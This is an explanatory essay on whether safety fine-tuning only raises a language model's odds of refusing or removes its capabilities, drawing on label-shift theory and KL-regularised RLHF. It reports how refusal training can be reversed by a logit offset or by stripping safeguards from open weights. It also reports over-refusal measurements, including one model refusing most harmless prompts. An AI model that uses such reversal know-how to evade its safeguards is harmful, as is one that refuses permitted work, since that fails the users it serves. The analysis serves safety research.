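# Does safety fine-tuning shift output priors or remove underlying capabilities?

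## What safety fine-tuning is and what the question asks

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse or deflect harmful requests. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, either by showing the model example refusals or by rewarding refusals over harmful answers. A model that would once have answered a dangerous question now declines, but the refusal alone does not show how the training changed the model. The training may have made refusals more likely for all requests, or for dangerous ones in particular. It may have changed the answers the model would give if it complied, or removed its ability to answer at all.

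### From a request to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final linear layer converts that list into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

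Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one logit doubles that token's odds against all the rest.

A decoding rule picks one token from these probabilities, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples that a decoding rule draws from it, and the distinction matters for refusals. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 51% and the first word of an answer 49%. Greedy decoding then produces a refusal every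 time, but a small change to the logits that reverses their order makes it produce an answer every time. A measured refusal rate can therefore change sharply when the probabilities have hardly changed.

Every possible answer to a request belongs either to a refusal class or to a compliance class. The odds of refusing are the total probability of the first class divided by the total probability of the second. For a particular compliant answer y, the probability splits into two factors:

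P(y | request) = P(comply | request) × P(y | request, comply)

The second factor is the within-compliance distribution, which is how likely each answer is, given that the model answers. Much of the dispute over safety fine-tuning is about whether it changes only the first factor or both.

The classes are not always easy to separate. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models on refusal data in 44 languages and found that the models then refused more harmless requests. Most of this increase disappeared when they counted only full refusals, because most of the additional refusals were partial or hedged replies. A grader can count a hedged reply as a refusal or as an altered form of compliance, and the choice affects which kind of change the training appears to have caused.

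### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable across a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with further questions about Germany and Italy.

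Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same next-token objective but switches to curated pairs of requests and good answers. For safety, some pairs match a harmful request with a refusal. In the mix Neuwinger and colleagues used, refusals of harmful requests made up about a tenth of the training signal, and direct answers to harmless requests made up about a sixth. Many of those harmless requests were worded like the harmful ones. The rest of the signal came from general instruction data.

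In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of whole answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. An optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty discourages unnecessary change, but it does not confine the change to the odds of refusing.

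Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes typical safety pairs, in which the chosen answer is a refusal written by a person or generated by the model under instruction. When a person writes the refusal, the rejected answer is the model's own earlier response. Training on such pairs may do more than teach the model to choose one class of answer over the other. The DPO objective rewards a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities, and Lambert notes that training often lowers both, which may push probability towards text that appears in neither answer.

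Safety fine-tuning is thus a purpose that developers pursue through several of these stages, mixed in with training for helpfulness, mathematics or style, so simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models at successive stages and concluded that refusal appears mostly with instruction tuning, and that refusals of harmless requests rise too. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the success rate of multilingual attacks fell from 19.8% in the base model to 0.8% in the instruction-tuned release, while refusals of harmless prompts in a test set rose from 2.1% to 4.6%. For Apertus, another open model, attack success fell from 12.2% to 0.7%, but refusals of the same harmless prompts rose from 2.1% to 82.6%.

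The Llama release also scored 72.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, against 45.1 for its base model. Refusal training does not plausibly explain that gain. When the same researchers trained the two base models on their safety data alone, the MMLU score rose to 52.8 for Llama and fell from 60.1 to 52.6 for Apertus. Since the same treatment moved the scores in opposite directions, MMLU probably measures more than knowledge, such as how well a model follows the test's format.

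### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do under the best available elicitation, meaning the prompting, training or other methods that bring out its best performance. A tendency, which some authors call a propensity, is what the model does by default. In the mathematical model in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), more capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a tendency has an ideal range, and too little or too much of it causes failures. Refusal fits this description of a tendency, since a model can refuse too rarely or too often. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also criticise existing tests of tendencies for confusing them with capability or with refusal itself.

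Poor performance is similarly ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. It cites the case of a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the network's internal states can bring out, from absent ones, which the model has to acquire through training.

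A refusal by itself is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. Two models may refuse in identical words to explain how to make a poison gas, even though one could give a correct account but has a strong tendency to refuse, and the other has never learned the chemistry. In a commercial product, the refusal may not come from the model at all. Lin describes how the official DeepSeek-R1 app combined a model trained to avoid certain political subjects with separate filters on the company's servers, which interrupted or overwrote the model's responses.

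Researchers can also examine the model's representations, which are the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer between the request and the logits. A linear probe is a simple test of what a representation contains. The researcher collects representations of many requests labelled, for example, as harmful or harmless, and fits a weighted sum of the numbers so that it is high for one group and low for the other. If the sum also sorts new requests correctly, the representation contains that information in an easily readable form. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

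In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked models through training. They report that supervised fine-tuning substantially moves and bends the geometry of the internal representations associated with a behaviour, while reward-based training largely keeps the geometry the model already had and changes how often, and how readily, the model occupies each part of it. If that holds for refusal, the two main training methods may affect it differently, and a single answer for all safety fine-tuning would be too coarse. However, "rewriting" here refers to internal states, whose geometry could move a good deal while the model's compliant answers stayed much the same.

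### Four possible effects

Suppose a model follows instructions but has had no safety fine-tuning. A user asks it two chemistry questions, a harmless one about why vinegar fizzes on baking soda and a harmful one about how to make a poison gas. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Effect of training | Refuses harmless question | Refuses harmful question | Answer to the harmful question, if the model complies |
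|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 10% | Detailed and correct |
| Constant offset | 34% | 85% | As before |
| Request-dependent offset | 2% | 99% | As before |
| Rewriting | Any rate | Any rate | Different, for example vague; the old answer is still recoverable |
| Removal | Any rate | Any rate | Poor, however anyone asks |

A constant offset multiplies the odds of refusing by the same factor for every request, which adds a fixed number to the log-odds. In the table, the factor is 50 and the number added is 3.9. The model still refuses the harmful question more often than the harmless one, but only because it did so before training, and the gap in log-odds remains 2.4. It now refuses a third of the harmless questions. In this case, training has changed only the output prior, which is the probability a model gives to each class of answer before it considers the particular request. A fixed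 correction to the logits could undo this kind of change.

With a request-dependent offset, the odds of refusal rise more for harmful requests. In the table, they double for the harmless question and increase a thousandfold for the harmful one, so the training has sharpened the distinction. Any change in refusal rates can be described this way after the fact by choosing a separate offset for each request. The hypothesis is therefore testable only if it includes a further claim, either that the within-compliance distribution has not changed or that the offset depends on specified features of the request.

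Rewriting changes that distribution. When the model does answer the poison-gas question, it now gives generalities about toxicity instead of a procedure. It may also add laboratory safety warnings to its answer to the vinegar question. Changing the refusal odds back would not restore the earlier answers, although a different prompt or further training might.

If safety fine-tuning has removed the capability, no elicitation method can recover a good answer. The model may refuse, or it may comply fluently and get the chemistry wrong. Removal could also damage the harmless answer, since the two questions draw on overlapping knowledge. Removal is the hardest of the four possibilities to demonstrate, because when one elicitation attempt fails, another might still succeed. Recovering a good answer through further training doesn't rule out removal either, since that training may have taught the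 model the missing chemistry instead of revealing knowledge it still had.

The two middle cases are at least as plausible as a shift in the prior or the removal of the capability, though people often argue as if those were the only two options. The effects can also occur together, with a large offset on most requests, some rewriting, and real loss in a narrow area. The location of the change doesn't settle the question. Lin rejects the picture of fine-tuning as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because fine-tuning updates the same weights that encode knowledge and skills. Lin is right about the weights, but an update spread across all of them could still change the outputs only by an offset.

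For the same reason, showing that a capability has survived does not prove a prior shift. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to weapons, using the probability the model gave each option so that a refusal could not hide the answer. Most of the original Llama-3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%, but the original and modified models had nearly the same accuracy. This is good evidence against wholesale removal. It leaves the other three effects open, because multiple-choice answers do not show what a free-form answer would have contained or whether the offset was the same for every request.

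### Why the answer matters

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain or edit them, and the developer can neither filter the outputs nor withdraw access. If safety fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to refuse, the released model still has the underlying capability, and the protection lasts only until someone reverses the change. If the training removed the capability, the release is safer by roughly the effort needed to teach it again.

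Tests for dangerous capabilities face the same problem. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give in practice. They tested original Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the product stayed below 0.05 for all except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied with more dangerous requests than the others. Without safeguards, the product rose with model size. A developer who tested only the versions with safeguards would have seen almost no difference in risk between the smallest model and the largest.

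## How a change of prior alters a classifier, and how it is corrected

A constant offset in the odds of refusal corresponds exactly to label shift in a classifier, where some classes become more common and nothing else changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a model in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months, about 0.1% of the model's predictions are positive, but in January 5% are. Nobody has altered the model, so the mix of patients must have changed. The true rate may exceed 5%, because the model was trained when pneumonia was very rare and so probably misses doubtful cases.

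### What label shift assumes

Let x stand for the input, here the X-ray, and y for the class, here sick or healthy. The prior p(y) is how common each class is. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is how often each kind of input occurs within a class. A classifier estimates the posterior p(y|x), which is the probability of each class given the input. Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak makes pneumonia more common, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before.

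Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues illustrate why the choice matters with a model whose only input is whether a patient coughs. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient would be no more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than before it. Assuming label shift instead leads to the sensible conclusion that the probability rises.

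Label shift is a natural assumption when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. With a language model, the request comes first and the answer follows, so there is no general reason to expect safety fine-tuning to behave like label shift. The theory is still useful because it predicts exactly how a model's outputs would change if only its prior changed, and researchers can compare that prediction with what real models do.

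### Why every input moves by the same amount

Bayes' rule gives the posterior before and after the shift:

p_old(y|x) = p(x|y) p_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y|x) = p(x|y) p_new(y) / p_new(x)

The term p(x|y) is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one divides the second by the first:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × w(y) × p_old(x) / p_new(x), where w(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y)

The last factor does not depend on the class and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the new posterior is proportional to the old posterior times the weight w(y). Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already described this formula as well known in their 2002 paper, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

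With two classes, refuse and comply, the odds are the ratio of the two posteriors. The shared factor cancels again, and taking logarithms gives:

new log-odds of refusal = old log-odds of refusal + log [w(refuse) / w(comply)]

The added term does not contain x, so the log-odds move by the same amount for every input. If the prior for refusal rises from 5% to 50%, the prior odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1. The odds of refusing then rise 19-fold for every request, which adds ln 19, or about 2.94, to the log-odds. A request that had a 10% refusal probability goes from odds of 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%.

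| Old refusal probability | New refusal probability | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 15 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 68% | 58 | 2.94 |
| 50% | 95% | 45 | 2.94 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 9 | 2.94 |

A pure change of prior shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request, but the probabilities change by very different amounts. A large rise in refusals of borderline requests, with hardly any change for clearly harmful ones, is therefore not evidence against a pure change of prior. The right test is to plot the new log-odds against the old. A pure change of prior puts every request on a line with a slope of 1, and the line's intercept is the size of the shift. If some kinds of request lie well off the line, the shift depends on the request. A slope other than 1 means that the model has become more or less decisive overall.

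A pure change of prior also leaves the within-compliance distribution unchanged, because it multiplies the probability of every compliant answer to a request by the same factor.

Average refusal rates are a poor guide to the offset, so it has to be estimated from the refusal probability for each prompt. Under true label shift, the mix of inputs changes along with the prior, but a comparison of two language models normally uses one fixed set of prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a refusal probability of 1% and the other half 99%. Adding an offset of 2.94 to the log-odds for each prompt raises these probabilities to 16.1% and 99.9%, so the average goes from 50% to 58%. The log-odds of the average rise by only 0.32, about a ninth of the offset.

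### Logit adjustment

Anyone who knows both priors can correct a trained classifier without retraining it. Multiplying a class's probability by w(y) is the same as adding log w(y) to its logit, so the correction is one fixed number per class. Statisticians used such corrections for two-class problems well before deep learning. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) developed the idea for neural networks trained on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few.

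Ordinary accuracy is a bad target when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of requests deserve an answer, a classifier that never refuses is wrong only 5% of the time. The balanced error avoids this problem by averaging the error rates of the two classes. The classifier that never refuses has an error rate of 0% on requests that deserve an answer and 100% on the rest, so its balanced error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

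The balanced error equals the ordinary error in a world where all classes are equally common. In that world, the best choice for an input x is the class with the highest p(x|y). Bayes' rule makes p(x|y) proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so a classifier that estimates p(y|x) only needs to have its estimate divided by the prior. In terms of logits, the rule is to choose the class with the highest value of

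f_y(x) − τ log π_y

Here f_y(x) is the logit of class y, π_y is the share of that class in the training data, and τ is a tuning parameter. If the softmax probabilities equal the true posteriors, τ = 1 gives the optimal decision. With τ = 1 and 5% refusals in the training data, the rule adds 3.00 to the refusal logit and 0.05 to the compliance logit. The net offset is 2.94 because the correction again takes the refusal prior from 5% to 50%.

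The same adjustment can go into the training loss:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y(x) + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + τ log π_k) ]

Training adds τ log π to each class's logit, and this term is larger for common classes. With τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the logit plus this term matches the ordinary posterior. The logit alone then encodes the posterior for equally common classes, so at test time the user drops the term and picks the class with the highest logit. Menon and colleagues prove that this loss is Fisher consistent for the balanced error, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss also minimises the balanced error. They warn against using both versions together, because that subtracts the prior twice. On four image data sets, each version gave a lower balanced error than ordinary training.

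The correction has to be additive. An alternative called weight normalisation divides each class's score by a positive number that is smaller for rare classes. Division of this kind cannot change a score's sign, so a rare class with a negative score will always rank below a class with a positive one. Adding a large enough offset to the rare class's score can make it rank first.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies in the training data can be a poor choice of prior to subtract, and instead computes the prior from the trained model's predicted probabilities. This matters for language models because counting refusals in the pretraining text does not give a model's output prior. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) adds that the adjustment is unbiased only if the unadjusted model's probabilities match the posterior in the training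 data. It also notes that the same formula works for any target prior, not just a uniform one.

### Estimating an unknown prior from a confusion matrix

New data usually have no labels, so the new prior has to be estimated. Suppose a classifier marks requests that belong in the refusal class, which make up 5% of the original data. On labelled examples held back from training, it marks 90% of the requests that it should mark (the hit rate) and 10% of those that it should not (the false-alarm rate). In a new batch, it marks 54% of the requests.

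Counting the marks is unreliable. In the original data the same classifier would mark 14% of requests, nearly three times the true share, because the false alarms on the large class outnumber the hits on the small one. Under label shift, however, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate carry over to the new batch, since they depend only on what the inputs in each class look like. If q is the true share of the refusal class in the new batch, then

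0.54 = 0.90q + 0.10(1 − q)

so q = 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. The true share is 55%.

For more classes, Lipton and colleagues write the same calculation with a confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out examples that the classifier assigns to class i and that really belong to class j. The method, which they call black-box shift estimation, has three steps:

1. Estimate C from the labelled held-out examples.
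2. Run the classifier on the new data and record the share μ_i that it assigns to each class.
3. Solve μ = Cw for the weights, which gives w = C⁻¹μ.

In the example, the weight is 11 for the refusal class (55% divided by 5%) and 0.47 for the compliance class (45% divided by 95%). The logarithm of their ratio, 3.15, is the offset that would correct the classifier's log-odds for the new batch. The idea goes back at least to epidemiology in the 1960s, and Saerens and colleagues treated it as the standard method in 2002. Lipton and colleagues added proofs of its accuracy and showed it works with neural networks on images.

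The method works even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or overconfident, because the confusion matrix measures its errors and the calculation removes them. It requires that label shift holds, that every class in the new data occurred in the old, and that the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible only if the hit rate differs from the false-alarm rate. If they are equal, the classifier's outputs contain no information about the class, and the formula divides by zero.

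The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of marks changes the estimate by 1.25 points when the rates are 90% and 10%, but by 25 points when they are 52% and 48%. The bound that Lipton and colleagues prove follows the same pattern, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to the amount of data but grows as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse.

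A failure of the label-shift assumption is harder to notice. Suppose people in the new batch disguise their harmful requests, and the hit rate falls to 70%. If the true share is still 55%, the classifier marks 43% of requests, and the formula gives an estimate of 41%. Nothing in the result indicates an error, because two classes and yes-or-no marks give one equation with one unknown, and any share of marks between 10% and 90% has a valid solution. Graded scores allow a check, because under label shift the whole distribution of scores in the new data must be a mixture of the two old distributions, one for each class. For the same reason, comparing log-odds request by request is a much stricter test of a change of prior than comparing refusal rates.

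Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, addressed the instability. With few examples, a confusion matrix can come close to having no inverse by chance alone, and inverting it can then produce wildly wrong weights. Their method estimates the departure from no shift, θ = w − 1. It looks for a θ that fits the data but adds a penalty proportional to the size of θ, so that large shifts need stronger evidence. The final weights are then

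w = 1 + λθ

where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the amount of data. A value of 0 leaves the classifier alone, and 1 applies the estimate in full. If θ in the example came out as before and λ were 0.5, the weight for refusal would fall from 11 to 6. The estimated share would be 30%, halfway between the old 5% and the unregularised 55%, and the offset would fall from 3.15 to 2.10. Such caution helps when data are scarce, and the researchers report accuracy gains of at least 10% from partial weights in that setting. It also has a cost, since a real and large shift looks smaller than it is.

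### Maximum likelihood and the EM procedure

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different estimator in 2002, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It is an instance of expectation–maximisation, or EM, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The procedure alternates between correcting the posteriors and re-estimating the prior:

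1. Start with the old prior as the estimate of the new one.
2. Multiply each posterior by the ratio of the estimated prior to the old prior, and rescale so that the probabilities for each input add up to one.
3. Average the corrected posteriors over the new data, and take the result as the next estimate of the prior.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops moving.

In the request classifier's original data, a marked request has a 32% probability of belonging to the refusal class, and an unmarked one has a 0.6% probability. In the new batch, 54% of requests are marked and 46% are unmarked, so the average probability is 17.6%. Using 17.6% as the prior raises the two probabilities to 66% and 2.3%, which average 36.6%. Repeating these EM steps gives estimates of 48.1%, 52.5% and 54.1%, and the sequence settles at 55%. The confusion matrix gave the same answer, because a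 classifier with only two possible scores provides no information beyond its marks. EM has an advantage when the scores are finer, because a request with a score of 99% then counts for more than one with 51%.

The procedure searches for the prior that makes the new inputs most probable. Saerens and colleagues worried that the search might stop at a local peak of this likelihood instead of the highest one. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) later showed that the likelihood has no lower peaks. Its logarithm is concave because it is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the prior.

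To test the procedure, Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with 500 examples of each class, then changed the class shares in the test data. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while correcting them with the true prior gave 94.0%. On a diabetes data set, where the share of one class fell from 50% in training to 20% in testing, the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%.

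If the prior has not changed, correcting for a change can only add noise. In the artificial problem, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9% when the classes were still equally common. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to compare how probable the new data are under the old prior and under the estimated one. In their experiment, the test detected every real change in all ten repetitions and raised no false alarms. Lipton and colleagues test for a shift by checking whether the classifier's predictions have the same distribution on old and new data. Both tests assume label shift, so a positive result does not show that only the prior has changed.

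### Why calibration matters

EM treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities, so the classifier should be calibrated. When a calibrated classifier gives inputs an 80% probability of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works out how miscalibrated confidence affects the estimate for a simple classifier with two classes that are equally common in the original data. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence, and the true share of refusals in the new data is 20%. It then marks 26% of the new requests as refusals. If it reported 90% confidence, maximum likelihood would estimate the share at exactly 20%. With 99% confidence the estimate is 25.5%, because the method treats nearly all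 the marks as correct and allows for too few false alarms. If the classifier were underconfident and reported 80%, the estimate would be 10%.

In this example the error is proportional to the size of the true shift and to the degree of miscalibration. It disappears when there is no shift, so a check on the original data would not reveal it. More generally, Garg and colleagues split the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate into a part due to limited sample size, which shrinks with the square root of the amount of new data, and a part due to miscalibration, which no amount of new unlabelled data reduces.

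Their analysis also explains how the two families of estimators are related. Building a confusion matrix is a coarse form of calibration. It replaces the classifier's confidence scores with measured frequencies, but gives every input with the same predicted class the same probability. When Garg and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood method probabilities from a confusion matrix, it performed about as well as black-box shift estimation. With finer calibration, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. The advantage of maximum likelihood therefore comes from the information in the graded probabilities, not from how it fits them.

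The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often leaves a systematic bias, with the average prediction for a class too high or too low. Their bias-corrected version also adds a constant to the logit of each class. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the temperature and the class constants on labelled data from the original distribution.
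2. Average the calibrated probabilities over those data, and use the averages as the old prior.
3. Find the new prior by maximum likelihood on the unlabelled new data.
4. Reweight the calibrated probabilities by the ratio of the new prior to the old.

Alexandari and colleagues justify using the second step instead of counting the labels by considering data in which nothing has shifted. A sound method should then return the old prior, and EM does so only if the old prior equals the average prediction. If leftover bias makes the two differ, EM estimates a shift where there was none.

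Alexandari and colleagues tested the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and changed the class shares at random. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000, for their most extreme shifts and samples of 8,000 images. The two confusion-matrix methods are the versions that average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions.

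| Calibration | EM | Black-box shift estimation | Regularised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Without good calibration, EM was by far the worst of the three methods, and temperature scaling barely helped. Calibrating with the class constants made EM the best, while the confusion-matrix methods hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, however, which has a hundred classes, the regularised method had the lowest error when the shift was mild and the sample large.

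A change of prior adds a constant to each class's logit, but a miscalibrated classifier may also be off by a constant per class, so the two look identical in the logits. Telling them apart requires labelled data from the original distribution. A constant offset between two versions of a language model could therefore be a change of prior in the strict sense, or equally a uniform bias towards refusing that corresponds to no real change in how often refusal is appropriate. The distinction matters less for the question of what training did to the model, because the same correction reverses both.

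### Incremental updates and the limits of correction

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) try to loosen the calibration requirement. Their method relies on the fact that a good classifier is rarely wrong when it is very confident. It sets a confidence threshold, accepts the predicted labels of all new inputs above it, and counts the classes among them to get a first estimate of the new prior. It then goes through the remaining inputs from the most to the least confident. It reweights each input's probabilities with the current estimate, takes the most probable class, and adds that label to the count, which updates the estimate for the next input. A last pass over all the inputs, with the final estimate as the prior, gives the result.

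EM averages the probabilities, so they all have to be accurate. The incremental method uses only the top label after reweighting, so a moderately wrong probability does no harm as long as the right class still ranks first. On CIFAR-10 with extreme shifts and bias-corrected calibration on 2,500 labelled examples, the incremental method had a mean squared error of 0.00207, compared with 0.00316 for EM and 0.00466 for the regularised confusion-matrix method.

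Calibration was still necessary under the weaker requirement. Without it, the incremental method's error in the same setting was 12.62, slightly better than EM's 14.06 but far worse than the regularised method's 5.27. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the incremental method did slightly worse than EM when the classifier was calibrated only by temperature scaling. The method also depends on its first batch of confident labels. If a classifier is confidently wrong about one class, the initial count is wrong and later updates build on that error.

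Zhang and colleagues doubt that a better estimate of the priors helps much, and conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers to new priors do not reliably improve them. When they used the estimated priors to correct the classifier's predictions, accuracy did not change significantly under milder shifts. Under extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes) fell sharply. Alexandari and colleagues had reported larger gains in accuracy on the same kind of images, of almost 6 percentage points for extreme shifts and less than 1 point for mild ones, but they did not measure recall in that comparison.

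The fall in recall results from the target and can occur even when the estimates are accurate. Correcting towards a prior dominated by a few classes assigns doubtful inputs to those classes. This is right more often than not, so accuracy rises, but the classifier finds fewer members of the rare classes. Logit adjustment for the balanced error has the opposite effect. It finds more rare cases but also labels more common cases as rare. Neither correction makes the classifier better at telling two classes apart, because adding a constant to the log-odds does not change how the inputs are ranked.

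## The view that safety training re-weights what the model could already say

The simplest account of safety training is that it makes refusals more likely and leaves the model's other answers as they were. On this account, safety training changes the model the way logit adjustment changes a classifier. The best argument for this account is that the exact solution to the objective developers optimise in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a re-weighted copy of the starting model.

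### What penalised reward training aims at

For a single request, let π₀(y) be the probability the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over the trained model's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the same answers, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

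Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the penalty. The best possible model would then put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective, which becomes

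β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique maximizer. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The formula also has the same form as the correction for label shift.

The optimum cannot include an answer that the starting model gives zero probability, because the penalty would be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also proves that the optimum never gives zero probability to an answer the starting model could produce. Taken literally, these results mean that ideal training doesn't add or remove possible answers.

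This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the softmax function gives every string of tokens some positive probability. The limit on how far training can move the probabilities matters more, and it depends on β. If β is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an answer that starts out a billion times less likely than another will remain less likely. If β is 0.001, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to constrain training in practice.

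*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula without training the language model. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a separate small network to predict how much reward each will earn, then drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. On simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, this did better than prompting. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that updates the weights. None of the tasks involved refusal, but the result shows that selecting among a fixed model's outputs can achieve what reinforcement learning achieves, provided a separate network evaluates those outputs.

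### A reward for refusing

The formula has a simple consequence for any two answers, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive by dividing one probability by the other:

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of β.

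Now suppose that the reward depends only on whether the answer refuses. Every refusal earns r_R and every compliant answer earns r_C. Adding up the formula over each class gives

π*(refuse) = π₀(refuse) × exp(r_R/β) / Z

π*(comply) = π₀(comply) × exp(r_C/β) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second, and writing Δr for r_R − r_C, gives

new odds of refusing = old odds of refusing × exp(Δr/β)

All compliant answers earn the same reward, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. The result is exactly equivalent to a change of prior, with exp(Δr/β) replacing w(refuse)/w(comply), and it shifts the log-odds of refusal by Δr/β.

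If Δr = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the offset is 5, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 148. If the starting model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, the odds go from 1:19 to about 7.8:1, and the refusal rate rises to 89%. If it refuses a harmless request 0.1% of the time, that rate rises to 13%.

A developer would probably find both numbers unsatisfactory. Raising the refusal rate on harmful requests to 99% would take an offset of 7.5, and the model would then also refuse 65% of the harmless requests. Rewarding refusal as such can only make use of the distinction the starting model already makes between harmful and harmless requests.

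### Rewards that depend on more than refusing

Real reward models score an answer together with its request, so they can reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. Suppose Δr is 0.5 for the harmful request and −0.5 for the harmless one. The refusal rate for the harmful request still rises to 89%, but the rate for the harmless one falls from 0.1% to less than 0.001%. Compliant answers to each request keep their relative probabilities, so the change is an offset that depends on the request. The formula applies to each request separately and allows any pattern of offsets. It doesn't explain how the network computes the pattern, and training could have added the ability to tell the requests apart even if it added no new answers.

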